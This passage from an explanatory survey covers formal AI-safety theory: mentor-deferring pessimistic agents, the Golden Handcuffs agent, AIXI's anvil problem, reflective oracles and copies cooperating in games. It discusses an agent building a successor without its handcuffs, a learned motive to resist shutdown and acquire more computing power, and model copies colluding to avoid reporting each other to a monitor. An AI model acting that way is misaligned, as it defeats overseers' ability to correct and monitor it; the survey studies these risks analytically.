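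To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's policy from its beliefs, then calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were true. It hands over control if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it defers less and less often.

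What Cohen and Hutter add is a safety result that does not require designers to describe the disaster they fear. Let $E$ be any event that has not yet happened, and let $\mu$ be the true environment. Now imagine an environment $\mu_E$ that is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and pays 0 for ever afterwards. Until then, both predict the same observations, so no evidence can lower the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always keeps $\mu_E$ in its set. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or defers. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

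$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment and $c_E$ is the weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$.

The environment $\mu_E$ poses the same kind of threat as the dogmatic prior, one that no experience can refute. In AIXI this was a defect, because the threat made the agent follow an arbitrary policy. Cohen and Hutter use it to make an agent follow precedent, and they add a mentor so that the agent can still learn.

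The agent may need to be very pessimistic. If $w(\mu)$ is 1/100 and $c_E$ is 1/1,000, the formula guarantees 99% safety only when $\beta$ is at least 0.9999999. As a remedy, Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long period first, so that the true environment has gained weight by the time the agent takes over.

The pessimist can improve on its mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin on every step to choose between two actions, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will choose heads more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is. Both actions are familiar, so caution does not stop the agent from preferring the better one.

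Cohen and Hutter also argue, informally, that pessimism discourages wireheading. In the earlier example of the camera and the card, a pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses about its reward would judge the test by the less favourable one, under which cheating earns little. They ask readers to demand more rigour before trusting this argument.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen found a simpler way to make an agent cautious. Their Golden Handcuffs agent is an ordinary Bayesian maximiser that does not build a set of worst cases. It considers rewards as low as $-L$ possible, so after a long run of good rewards it has little more to gain and, as far as it can tell, a lot to lose.

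Take the version of the example in which one use of $b$ can never be undone, and let $L = 9$. Under the second hypothesis, $b$ now brings a reward of −9 for ever, so its value is

$$\tfrac34\times 1+\tfrac14\times(-9)=-1.5 .$$

Action $a$ is still worth 0.5, and the agent now prefers it. The agent took the gamble when the worst imaginable outcome was a reward of 0.

If $b$ were the only action available, the agent's best value would be −1.5. This is below the threshold of −1, so the agent would hand control to a mentor. The mentor would also have to take $b$, but when several actions look equally bad to the agent, a mentor may know which is safe.

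In general, if the agent assigns probability $p$ to receiving the minimum reward forever, its value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. It therefore hands over once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 20% for $L = 9$ and 0.2% for $L = 999$.

On each step $t$, the agent follows this procedure:

1. If a mentor's turn is still under way, that mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the highest value it can expect. If this is −1 or less, any of the mentors takes control for one step.
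3. Whatever the value is, with probability $\eta(t)$ the agent picks a mentor at random, and that mentor takes control for $H(t)$ steps.
4. If neither trigger hands over control, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The value trigger is there for safety. The random trigger lets the agent learn from strategies that it would not have tried itself. Ebtekar and Cohen's regret theorem uses the schedule

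$$\eta(t)=t^{-1/3},\qquad H(t)=\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)} .$$

The turns become rarer but longer, because a strategy that pays off late looks bad if the mentor stops too soon.

The theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors, excluding any that the agent selects too rarely to learn from. The agent's shortfall on each step is the amount by which its value is below the best mentor's, or zero if it is not below. The expected sum of the squared shortfalls over $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\ln T$, so the average squared shortfall per step approaches zero. Cohen and Hutter had proved only that their agent eventually matches a single mentor, without saying how quickly.

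This comparison also starts from the agent's current position, so it does not count the loss from a trap the agent has already entered. The safety theorem covers avoiding traps.

The constants in the bound are large. Suppose that there is one mentor, $L = 9$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-10}$, which assumes that ten bits are enough to describe the world. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the total over $T$ steps is at most $T$ even without the theorem. The theorem improves on this trivial limit only after more than 60 billion steps. An actual agent might learn much faster than the theorem guarantees.

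### How often the mentors are in control

For each step on which the agent is free to choose, a mentor's turn begins with probability $\eta$ and lasts $H$ steps. Otherwise the agent acts once. Leaving aside handovers for safety, the mentors' share of control near step $t$ is therefore about

$$\frac{\eta H}{1-\eta+\eta H}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the schedule gives the following shares.

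| Step | Chance that a turn begins | Length of a turn | Mentors' share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 11.5 steps | 56% |
| 1 million | 1% | 23 steps | 19% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 34.5 steps | 3% |

If the agent takes one step per second, it reaches its thousandth step after 17 minutes and its billionth after about 32 years. A more far-sighted agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, needs even more help. Each turn lasts ten times as long, and the mentors still have about 26% of the control near step one billion.

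Handovers for safety add less when $L$ is small. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the value trigger fires, over the agent's whole life, is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

With the same numbers as before, this is about 620 steps. The bound depends on the true rewards never being negative. As the agent keeps receiving good rewards, it rules out hypotheses that predicted −9 by now.

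### Why new events lower the agent's value

The safety theorem relies on a measure of novelty called stopping complexity. The stopping complexity of a moment in the agent's history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment. The program "halt the first time the agent opens the valve" is short, so the first opening of the valve has low stopping complexity. An uneventful moment in the middle of a routine usually has high stopping complexity, because a program needs many bits to single it out.

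A related quantity, the stopping probability $M_{\text{stop}}$, is the chance that a program made of random bits halts at exactly a given moment. This chance is higher when a short program halts then. Since a program can halt only once, these probabilities add up to less than 1 along any history. At most 99 moments in the agent's life can therefore have a stopping probability of 1% or more, so it cannot keep finding everything new.

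The proof combines any environment that fits the agent's experience with any program that halts at the present moment. The combination is a slightly longer program that behaves like the environment until the other program halts, and then gives a reward of $-L$ for ever. It fits the agent's experience so far exactly as well as the original environment does. Adding up the weights of all such combinations shows that the probability of receiving $-L$ for ever is at least a fixed constant times $M_{\text{stop}}$. If $L$ is large enough, this lowers the agent's value to −1 or below and a mentor takes over. The same calculation applies to the moment just after an action, so the agent will not take an action that would create such a moment.

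The result for events follows directly. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can decide whether event $E$ has just occurred. If

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is the same constant for all events, the agent never triggers $E$ until one of its mentors has done so. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee held only with high probability and depended on the complexity of the true environment. This one has no exceptions and does not depend on that complexity.

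Ebtekar and Cohen regard low stopping complexity as a sign of Knightian uncertainty, since the agent has no experience of what follows. They represent this uncertainty within a single prior, whereas others use worst-case reasoning over several priors. They mention a variant that keeps imagined rewards between 0 and 1 and assigns $-L$ to any missing probability. This variant is an instance of the Choquet integral.

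### What counts as simple

Every additional bit in the description of $E$ doubles the $L$ that the theorem requires. If $K(E)+C$ is 30 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text, $L$ must be about a billion. With the other numbers unchanged, the limit on safety handovers rises to more than 70 billion steps, and the regret bound isn't useful until after $10^{58}$ steps. Both figures are upper limits, but raising $L$ to satisfy one theorem clearly weakens the bounds from the other.

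The theorem also requires that a program can recognise the event from the agent's actions, observations and rewards, so it doesn't cover harm that leaves no trace in them. In practice, it also doesn't cover harm that only a very long program could recognise, which probably includes most of what people mean by injury or deception.

The catastrophe can be complex, as long as something simple happens for the first time at the same moment. For example, a short program can recognise the first message that the agent sends to an outside network, even though nobody can write one that recognises every harmful message. A sufficiently cautious agent would leave that first message to a mentor.

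This protection wears off as the mentors trigger $E$. If $L$ is 1,000 times the required minimum, the theorem rules out the agent triggering $E$ only until the mentors have done so 36 times. Once the mentors have sent enough ordinary messages, sending a message is no longer new, and the agent may send a harmful one unless some other simple description distinguishes it from the ordinary ones.

The measure also flags events that hardly matter. "Halt at step one million" is a short program, so a sufficiently large $L$ makes the agent defer at that step even if nothing unusual is happening. More seriously, the agent treats good and bad novelty alike. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent will not achieve something that requires more skill than any mentor has if a short program can recognise that achievement. It can still outperform its mentors by making better choices among familiar actions,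 as the pessimist did with the coin.

### Who could be the mentor

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the mentor could be a pilot for flying, a surgeon for surgery, or an existing AI system that people trust but want to improve on. The mentor only has to know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. This is an advantage over having a human watch the agent and block its mistakes. People may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions simply because it would never occur to them, yet fail to spot the danger when an agent begins it.

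But the Golden Handcuffs agent can hand control to a mentor at any moment, in a situation that the agent or another mentor created. Even a careful mentor may not know how to continue safely from there, just as a careful surgeon may not know how to finish somebody else's operation safely. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers still need to study how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event under these conditions. A human mentor may also be too slow. If the agent takes a thousand steps per second, a turn of 35 steps is over before a person can react, so the mentor would have to be a program. Someone would then have to establish that the program is safe, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

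Adding mentors helps performance, because the regret theorem compares the agent with the best mentor, but it weakens safety, because the agent may cause an event once any mentor has caused it. If all the mentors are short programs, "an action that no mentor would ever take" is a simple event, and a large enough $L$ prevents the agent from ever taking such an action. Michael Cohen and others had reached a similar result in 2025 by keeping a reward-maximising agent close to a demonstrated human policy. A human mentor has no short program, so the guarantee for short-program mentors would not apply.

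Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested their agent, and no computer could run it exactly. Cohen and Hutter's method of considering only events that a program can recognise quickly would make it computable, but still very slow. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs. The safety theorem may cover the first such attempt, if a short program can recognise it and no mentor has built anything similar. But if mentors regularly write and run software, the successor would not look new. A mentor who later took control of the original agent might have no way to stop its successor.

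## Dropping the assumption that the agent stands outside its world

An agent that builds a successor puts a new program into its environment. AIXI can reason about programs in its environment, but it cannot represent itself as a program, because in its formula the environment affects the agent only through percepts. Real systems are part of their environment, so their hardware can break, their code can change, and other agents can study them and predict what they will do.

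The worry about hardware, known as the anvil problem, is that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop printing percepts when the anvil falls, and AIXI treats the end of percepts as the end of all reward. But no hypothesis describes an anvil that damages the process by which AIXI chooses. Experience may not help, because an agent that is still receiving percepts has survived everything it has tried. As long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk of death on the path it follows falls towards zero, regardless of the true risk.

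AIXI also plans as though its formula will select all its later actions, so it cannot evaluate a change to its code. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* examines AIXItl, a version with limits on its running time and on the length of the programs it considers. If someone connects AIXItl's output to its own source code, the result is no longer AIXItl. Even if the agent still counts as AIXItl on the first step, it would start without a good model of self-modification, so it would very probably replace itself with something useless.

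Even thinking can have physical consequences. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a box from which an agent can take one prize, or all ten if it first does a very long calculation. The calculation heats the agent's computer, which triggers a thermometer in the box that destroys the prizes. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) thinks this example is weak, because an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would learn which ones lead to heat. He prefers a case in which overheating makes the hardware carry out actions the agent did not choose. AIXI would never learn to expect this, because it plans its own actions instead of predicting them.

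### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what changes when an agent is part of its world. Alexei plays a video game, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself. AIXI is a good theory of how Alexei works. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed channels for input and output, is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Nobody has a comparable theory of Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant divide what is missing into four problems, which they regard as aspects of a single one.

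| Problem | What an embedded agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | Compare its options when its decision is one more fact about the world |
| Embedded world-models | Model a world that is larger than itself |
| Robust delegation | Build or become a more intelligent agent that keeps the original goals |
| Subsystem alignment | Avoid creating parts of itself that work against it |

Corrigibility belongs to robust delegation, since the overseers are in the position of an agent that has built something more intelligent than itself.

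The obvious approximations of AIXI don't solve the problem of size. Soares points out that an agent that considers only programs that run for at most $t$ steps per turn must itself run for more than $t$ steps to consider them all. Any world that contains this agent must also run for more than $t$ steps, so the agent assigns zero probability to its own existence.

The decision problem is stranger. Suppose an agent can take a \$5 note or a \$10 note and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the \$5 yields more, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10. Demski and Garrabrant show that with enough time to search, it takes the \$5:

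1. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get nothing".
2. Suppose the agent finds a proof of $P$. It then takes the \$5 and gets \$5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent does not take the \$10. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half is true as well.
4. The agent can therefore prove that if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $P$ then has a proof, and the agent eventually finds it.

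Thinking longer does not correct the mistake, because the agent's own choice makes the statement true. An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it will take the \$5, the expected value of taking the \$10 is zero divided by zero. Alexei avoids both problems because he treats his button presses as free inputs to the game.

### A formula for an agent inside its world

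Orseau and Ring removed the boundary in stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are in the environment, but a separate computer with unlimited power still runs the code. On each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. Even at this stage, no agent can be guaranteed to do as well as others in every environment. For any agent, some environment gives it reward 0 for ever because of its code, while giving every other agent reward 1. AIXI's environments cannot treat agents differently based on their code, because they receive only the agent's actions.

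In the final stage the environment also runs the code. The best agent is then

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the initial program, which may be at most $\tilde l$ bits long, and $\pi_t$ is what the agent has become by step $t$. The distribution $\rho$ describes how the world changes the agent, $u$ gives the utility of each history, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. AIXI's formula contains a $\max$ at every step, but this one contains only one, at the start, because the agent's later decisions are among the events that $\rho$ predicts. Orseau and Ring write that, on this view, only whoever writes the first program exercises genuine choice.

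They illustrate the formula with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agent is a patch of cells containing a "heart" pattern, which moving patterns called gliders can destroy. The agent's utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Suppose the heart survives each step with probability 0.99 under one program and 0.9 under another. If the weights shrink by a tenth at each step and sum to 1, the programs are worth about 0.91 and 0.47, so the formula selects the first, whether or not it contains a model of itself.

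The formula lets designers state problems that AIXI cannot express, such as an agent's death or an attack on its memory. But they would need $\rho$ to use it, and Soares objects that $\rho$ already contains beliefs about the world, when a theory of embedded learning should explain how to form those beliefs. Orseau and Ring themselves say that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$. They also leave open which part of the world counts as the agent, since the boundary may blur as soon as the program starts to run. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

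Self-reference becomes a problem again when the agent has to do its own reasoning. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) introduces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on logic-based agents in this setting. One naive design puts off an important task forever because each version of the agent trusts the next to do it. Trying to avoid that mistake leads to the same obstacle that researchers met with tiling agents.

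### What researchers can prove about AIXI's failures

Many researchers claim that AIXI must fail as an embedded agent. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a solid proof of this, so they tried to write one.

The most direct way to drop the assumption that the agent stands outside its world is joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only percepts. Joint AIXI applies the universal prior to the whole sequence, as though a single program printed both the actions and the percepts, so the agent's own actions become evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight, and one gives a probability of 0.9 to the agent's next action while the other gives it 0.1. Once the agent takes that action, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, even before it sees any result.

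No program among joint AIXI's hypotheses can compute its actions, so the usual proof that a Bayesian learns to predict does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter proved a negative result for the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. Their example is an environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it as a percept. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct percepts falls to zero. For ordinary AIXI, that probability stays above a fixed positive level because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses.

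Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI avoids this failure if it rescales its probabilities to make up for programs that stop printing. It then learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, including the copying environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance.

Wyeth and Hutter proved a failure of prediction in the worst case, which is much narrower than the common claim. They could not show that joint AIXI fails when it chooses its own actions, because it may never produce the adversary's sequence. The theorems also don't cover anvils or changes to source code. The result belongs to the theory of agency, but it matters for safety arguments that assume AIXI is blind to its own hardware.

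### Recalculating past actions

Wyeth and Hutter propose a different fix for the anvil problem. They start from a gap in AIXI's definition, which does not specify how the agent should behave after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen. The simplest extension treats those actions as someone else's mistakes, which give the agent no evidence about its environment.

Wyeth illustrates the result with a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation can flip bits in its processor. Suppose a job in a radioactive room gives a reward of 1 if the robot does it properly and 0 if radiation makes it do something else, which happens half the time. A job elsewhere always gives a reward of 0.6. After each failure, the robot learns only that the wrong action gives no reward. It still values the radioactive job at 1, so it goes back, planning to behave properly this time, and gets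 an average reward of 0.5.

"Hardened" AIXI ignores its record of past actions and recalculates at every step what it would have chosen, given the percepts it received. Its recalculated history shows that it chose to do the job but the job did not get done, so it attributes the failure to the room. It learns that the job is worth 0.5 and chooses the one worth 0.6 instead. If a computable process corrupts its actions, hardened AIXI does exactly as well as ordinary AIXI would in a game that sometimes alters the player's moves. AIXI can learn about such games because they are among its hypotheses.

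This suggests a way to teach the agent about anvils. Before giving it powerful actuators, the engineers interfere with its processor in harmless ways and let it watch. It learns that disturbing this object breaks the link between its choices and their results, and the simplest extrapolation is that crushing the object would break the link permanently. Fox's reference entry *Anvil Problem* reports the cautious version of the claim, that redefining AIXI's behaviour may fix the problem in practice.

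Hutter thought AIXI would avoid the anvil because people who believed in immaterial souls still looked after their bodies. A critic replied that those people felt pain, and that people who cannot feel pain do blind themselves and jump off roofs. Wyeth accepts that designers may want sensors that reduce the reward when the body is at risk, and that engineers would have to protect the agent while it learns. The repair therefore relies on people supervising the agent early on, much as the agents in the previous section rely on a mentor.

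Another critic pointed out that the agent could predict the effect of losing computing power but not of gaining it, since it cannot work out what a more capable version of itself would do. Wyeth agrees that this is an open question and has a related worry. A real system would only approximate AIXI, so with more computing power it might recalculate its past choices, find them poor and classify them as corrupted. It could then conclude that computing power prevents corruption, and try to get more. He has not been able to prove whether this would happen.

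Solving the anvil problem creates a safety problem. An agent that has learned to protect its processor from anvils has also learned a reason to protect it from an engineer who wants to switch it off. An agent that doesn't recognise its own hardware may damage it by accident, but has one less motive to resist shutdown.

### How two players can predict each other

Hardened AIXI still cannot represent another agent as powerful as itself. Game theorists met the same difficulty in 1993, when Kalai and Lehrer studied players who learn about one another during a long game. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow, and such a player learns to predict the others. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players who believe everyone's strategy comes from that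 class. If a player considers only computable opponents, its best strategy may be incomputable, as AIXI's is. When two such players meet, neither considers the other's strategy possible.

Matching Pennies shows why more computing power is not enough. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs that have read each other's code and can predict each other perfectly. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. But the first can predict that, so it switches to tails. No pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting perfectly and playing to win, and if each program tries to simulate the other, neither ever finishes.

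Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solved this with an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. A question consists of a program $M$ that outputs 0 or 1, and a probability $p$. The oracle $O$ obeys two rules:

$$\Pr(M=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=1,\qquad \Pr(M=1)<p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=0.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents paradoxes. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. The oracle can't always answer "yes" or always answer "no", because either answer would be wrong. But it can answer "yes" half of the time, so that the program outputs 1 half of the time and both rules hold.

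In Matching Pennies, the method works as follows:

1. Let $p$ be the probability that the first player chooses heads and $q$ the probability that the second does. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0.
2. For the first player, heads is worth $q$ and tails is worth $1-q$. It therefore asks the oracle whether $q$ is above one half, and plays heads if the answer is yes.
3. For the second player, heads is worth $1-p$ and tails is worth $p$. It asks whether $1-p$ is above one half.
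4. Suppose $q$ were above one half. The first player would always play heads, so $p$ would be 1 and the second player would always play tails. Then $q$ would be 0, which is a contradiction. If $q$ were below one half, the same reasoning in reverse would make it 1.
5. So $q$ is exactly one half, and by the same argument so is $p$.

Both players choose at random, and all the randomness comes from the oracle. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use a reflective oracle in this way always reach a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of a game there is an oracle that produces it. In their model, an opponent is an ordinary part of the environment, as it should be for an embedded agent.

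In the same year, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor gave AIXI a reflective oracle and let its hypotheses consult the oracle too. This reflective AIXI is no harder to compute than its own hypotheses, so it can consider worlds that contain copies of itself. Some reflective oracles are also limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI. The agent still has unlimited computing power, which they consider a serious limitation. This leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

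*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses these oracles to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Earlier work had produced several impossibility results, and a 2016 version of the paper did not fully state or prove a solution to the original problem. The 2025 version constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. All the results are limit-computable. Bayesian players who know the game and repeat it forever come close to a Nash equilibrium. Those who do not know the game come close to one by Thompson sampling, a way of exploring that is dangerous in a game with traps.

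All the players have to consult the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. One oracle makes everyone keep left and another makes everyone keep right. Drivers who consult different oracles could each expect the other to follow the same convention as they do, and crash.

This work contributes more to the theory of agency than to safety, because a Nash equilibrium can be bad for everybody. For safety, it is mainly useful for modelling an AI system and a person who reason about each other. Wyeth suggests using it to study cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, with two agents of equal power. He considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents that reason about others no more intelligent than themselves. People who oversee a much more capable system have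 to reason about something more intelligent than they are.

### Agents that predict themselves

Reflective AIXI can represent its own copies, but it still plans as though it will control all of its future actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) had dropped that assumption. Its agent, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It looks only one step ahead and predicts what it will do after that. The proof that Self-AIXI performs well assumes that the best policy is among those it considers. The paper gives no example where this holds, but a reflective oracle supplies one.

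Wyeth combined the two designs. His self-reflective AIXI uses an oracle to predict one joint sequence of actions and percepts, and chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i\ \Big|\ h_{<t}\,a\Big].$$

The expectation covers the agent's own later actions and everything else that is uncertain. The robot at the nuclear site can therefore learn that it tends to misbehave in radioactive rooms, without recalculating its past. The agent also never assigns zero probability to a finite history, so an action it expects not to take cannot lead to division by zero. It is less clear what happens when the agent reads its own source code and those probabilities become extremely small.

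An agent that predicts its own actions, and so allows for losing control of them, may also doubt itself when it has no reason to. Wyeth illustrates this with an agent on an island that wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. In this example, arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent gives a probability of 40% to its future self choosing to swim, jumping in is worth 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would plan to jump and swim, for the same reason that it would plan to behave properly in the radioactive room.

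Wyeth's remedy was a theorem that an agent should perform almost as well as the best possible policy if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing by the same rule. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take, and he doubts the theorem is true as stated. Researchers on tiling agents faced a similar obstacle when they had to assume that an agent's later choices would be good.

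If someone repairs the theorem, it would help safety by describing an agent that allows for faults in its own hardware and still acts competently. At present the design shows only that an idealised agent can represent such faults. It does not make the agent accept correction, and the agent would not distinguish an overseer's intervention from any other loss of control.

### Cooperation between copies

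In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues also study agents that predict their own actions, but focus on what happens when several such agents meet. Their standard example is the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI. The first copy's rewards could be as follows.

| | Its twin cooperates | Its twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 2 | 0 |
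| It defects | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. Since neither copy can affect the other's choice, defecting always gains 1 more than cooperating, so both copies defect and get 1 each. Evidential decision theory also counts what an action is evidence for. If the agent believes that the other copy will make the same choice with probability $c$, then cooperating is worth $2c$ and defecting is worth $c+3(1-c)=3-2c$. The agent cooperates if $c$ is above 3/4, and two such copies get 2 each.

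In earlier work on cooperation between similar agents, the agents could often read each other's code or were given a score for how similar they were. Here the agents learn the similarity from experience, and the universal prior favours worlds in which they are similar. Suppose a program needs 1,000 bits to describe a second agent from scratch, but only 20 bits to add another copy of the first. The prior then gives the world with the copy $2^{980}$ times as much weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

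They also prove that if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents come close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how closely the others resemble it. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions that nobody takes. For example, an agent that always cooperates with its copy never sees what the copy would have done if the agent had defected.

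Most of this is a contribution to game theory, though Meulemans and colleagues hope it will help AI systems cooperate with people and with one another. Its implications for safety are mixed, because overseers do not always want AI systems to cooperate with one another. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to report misconduct by another, and both copies get more reward if neither is ever reported. The reasoning that leads the twins to cooperate would then lead both copies to keep quiet. The company could use a different model as the monitor, but separately developed agents can also arrive at similar strategies because they face similar tasks.

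## Dropping the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses

An agent inside its world is too small to hold a complete description of that world. Reflective oracles avoid this problem only for agents that all consult the same oracle. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel drop realisability and ask what an agent can still guarantee when none of its exact hypotheses is true.

### Learning the wrong action

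Suppose action $a$ always gives a reward of 0.5, while action $b$ gives a reward of either 1 or 0. On every step the agent sees what reward $b$ would have given, so it doesn't need to explore. The true probability that $b$ gives 1 is 40%, so $a$ is better. But the agent considers only two hypotheses, that this probability is 60% and that it is 10%. It starts with equal weights on the two, so it estimates the expected reward of $b$ as 0.35 and correctly chooses $a$.

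Each payment from $b$ multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. Each failure multiplies them by $0.4/0.9 = 4/9$. After ten typical steps, with four payments and six failures, the odds are

$$6^4\times\left(\tfrac{4}{9}\right)^6\approx 10 .$$

The agent now values $b$ at about 0.55 and switches to it. After 100 typical steps the odds are about ten billion to one. The agent keeps losing 0.1 per step, so after 1,000 steps it has lost about 100.

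Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so it cannot reveal that all of them are bad. In the long run it favours the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which for a true frequency $p$ and a predicted frequency $q$ is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This is 0.08 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.31 for the 10% hypothesis. The 60% hypothesis predicts better but leads to the worse action. The regret bound for pure prediction still holds, since the agent predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis, but the bound doesn't cover how the agent acts on its predictions.

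### Why the truth is usually missing

A third hypothesis of 40% would solve the problem, and AIXI includes that hypothesis. But an agent with limited computing power cannot always add the hypothesis it is missing. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states, and that the world performs far more computation than any agent in it.

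The assumption is even harder to satisfy when the environment contains other agents, as the grain-of-truth problem shows. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still regard that problem as open despite progress with reflective oracles, because they want a general and natural class of strategies.

The usual remedy is agnostic learning, in which the learner assumes nothing about the environment and tries to match the best policy in some class. Kosoy and Pathak think this is of little use for agents. When an agent learns only from the results of its own actions, its regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class, and for infinite classes there is often no guarantee.

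### Hypotheses that leave something open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2020, allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. An ordinary hypothesis assigns each action one probability distribution over outcomes, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis $h$ assigns each action $x$ a closed convex set of distributions $h(x)$, called a credal set. On each step, the outcome may come from any distribution in the set. The distribution may change from one step to the next and may depend on everything that has happened so far.

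A household robot, for example, could predict the movement of furniture with fixed probabilities but give only a range of probabilities for what people will do. The agent judges each action by the worst distribution that the hypothesis allows:

$$v_h(x)=\min_{P\in h(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for action $x$ and outcome $y$. If it knows that $h$ is true, it picks the action with the highest $v_h(x)$.

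In the example, suppose one hypothesis is that $b$ pays between 30% and 60% of the time. This is true but does not give the exact frequency. The worst case for $b$ under this hypothesis is 0.3, so the agent stays with $a$ and loses nothing.

The sets are convex because adding mixtures to a set doesn't change any decision. The expected reward under a mixture of two distributions lies between their expected rewards, so adding the mixture never lowers the minimum.

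*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses the Ellsberg paradox to illustrate the difference from ordinary probability. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a \$100 bet on either colour less if the ball comes from the second urn. No single prior can explain this, because the values of the two bets on the second urn would have to add up to \$100, so they couldn't both be below \$50, the value of each bet on the first. If a person instead allows any probability of red between 40% and 60%, each bet on the second urn is worth \$40 in the worst case.

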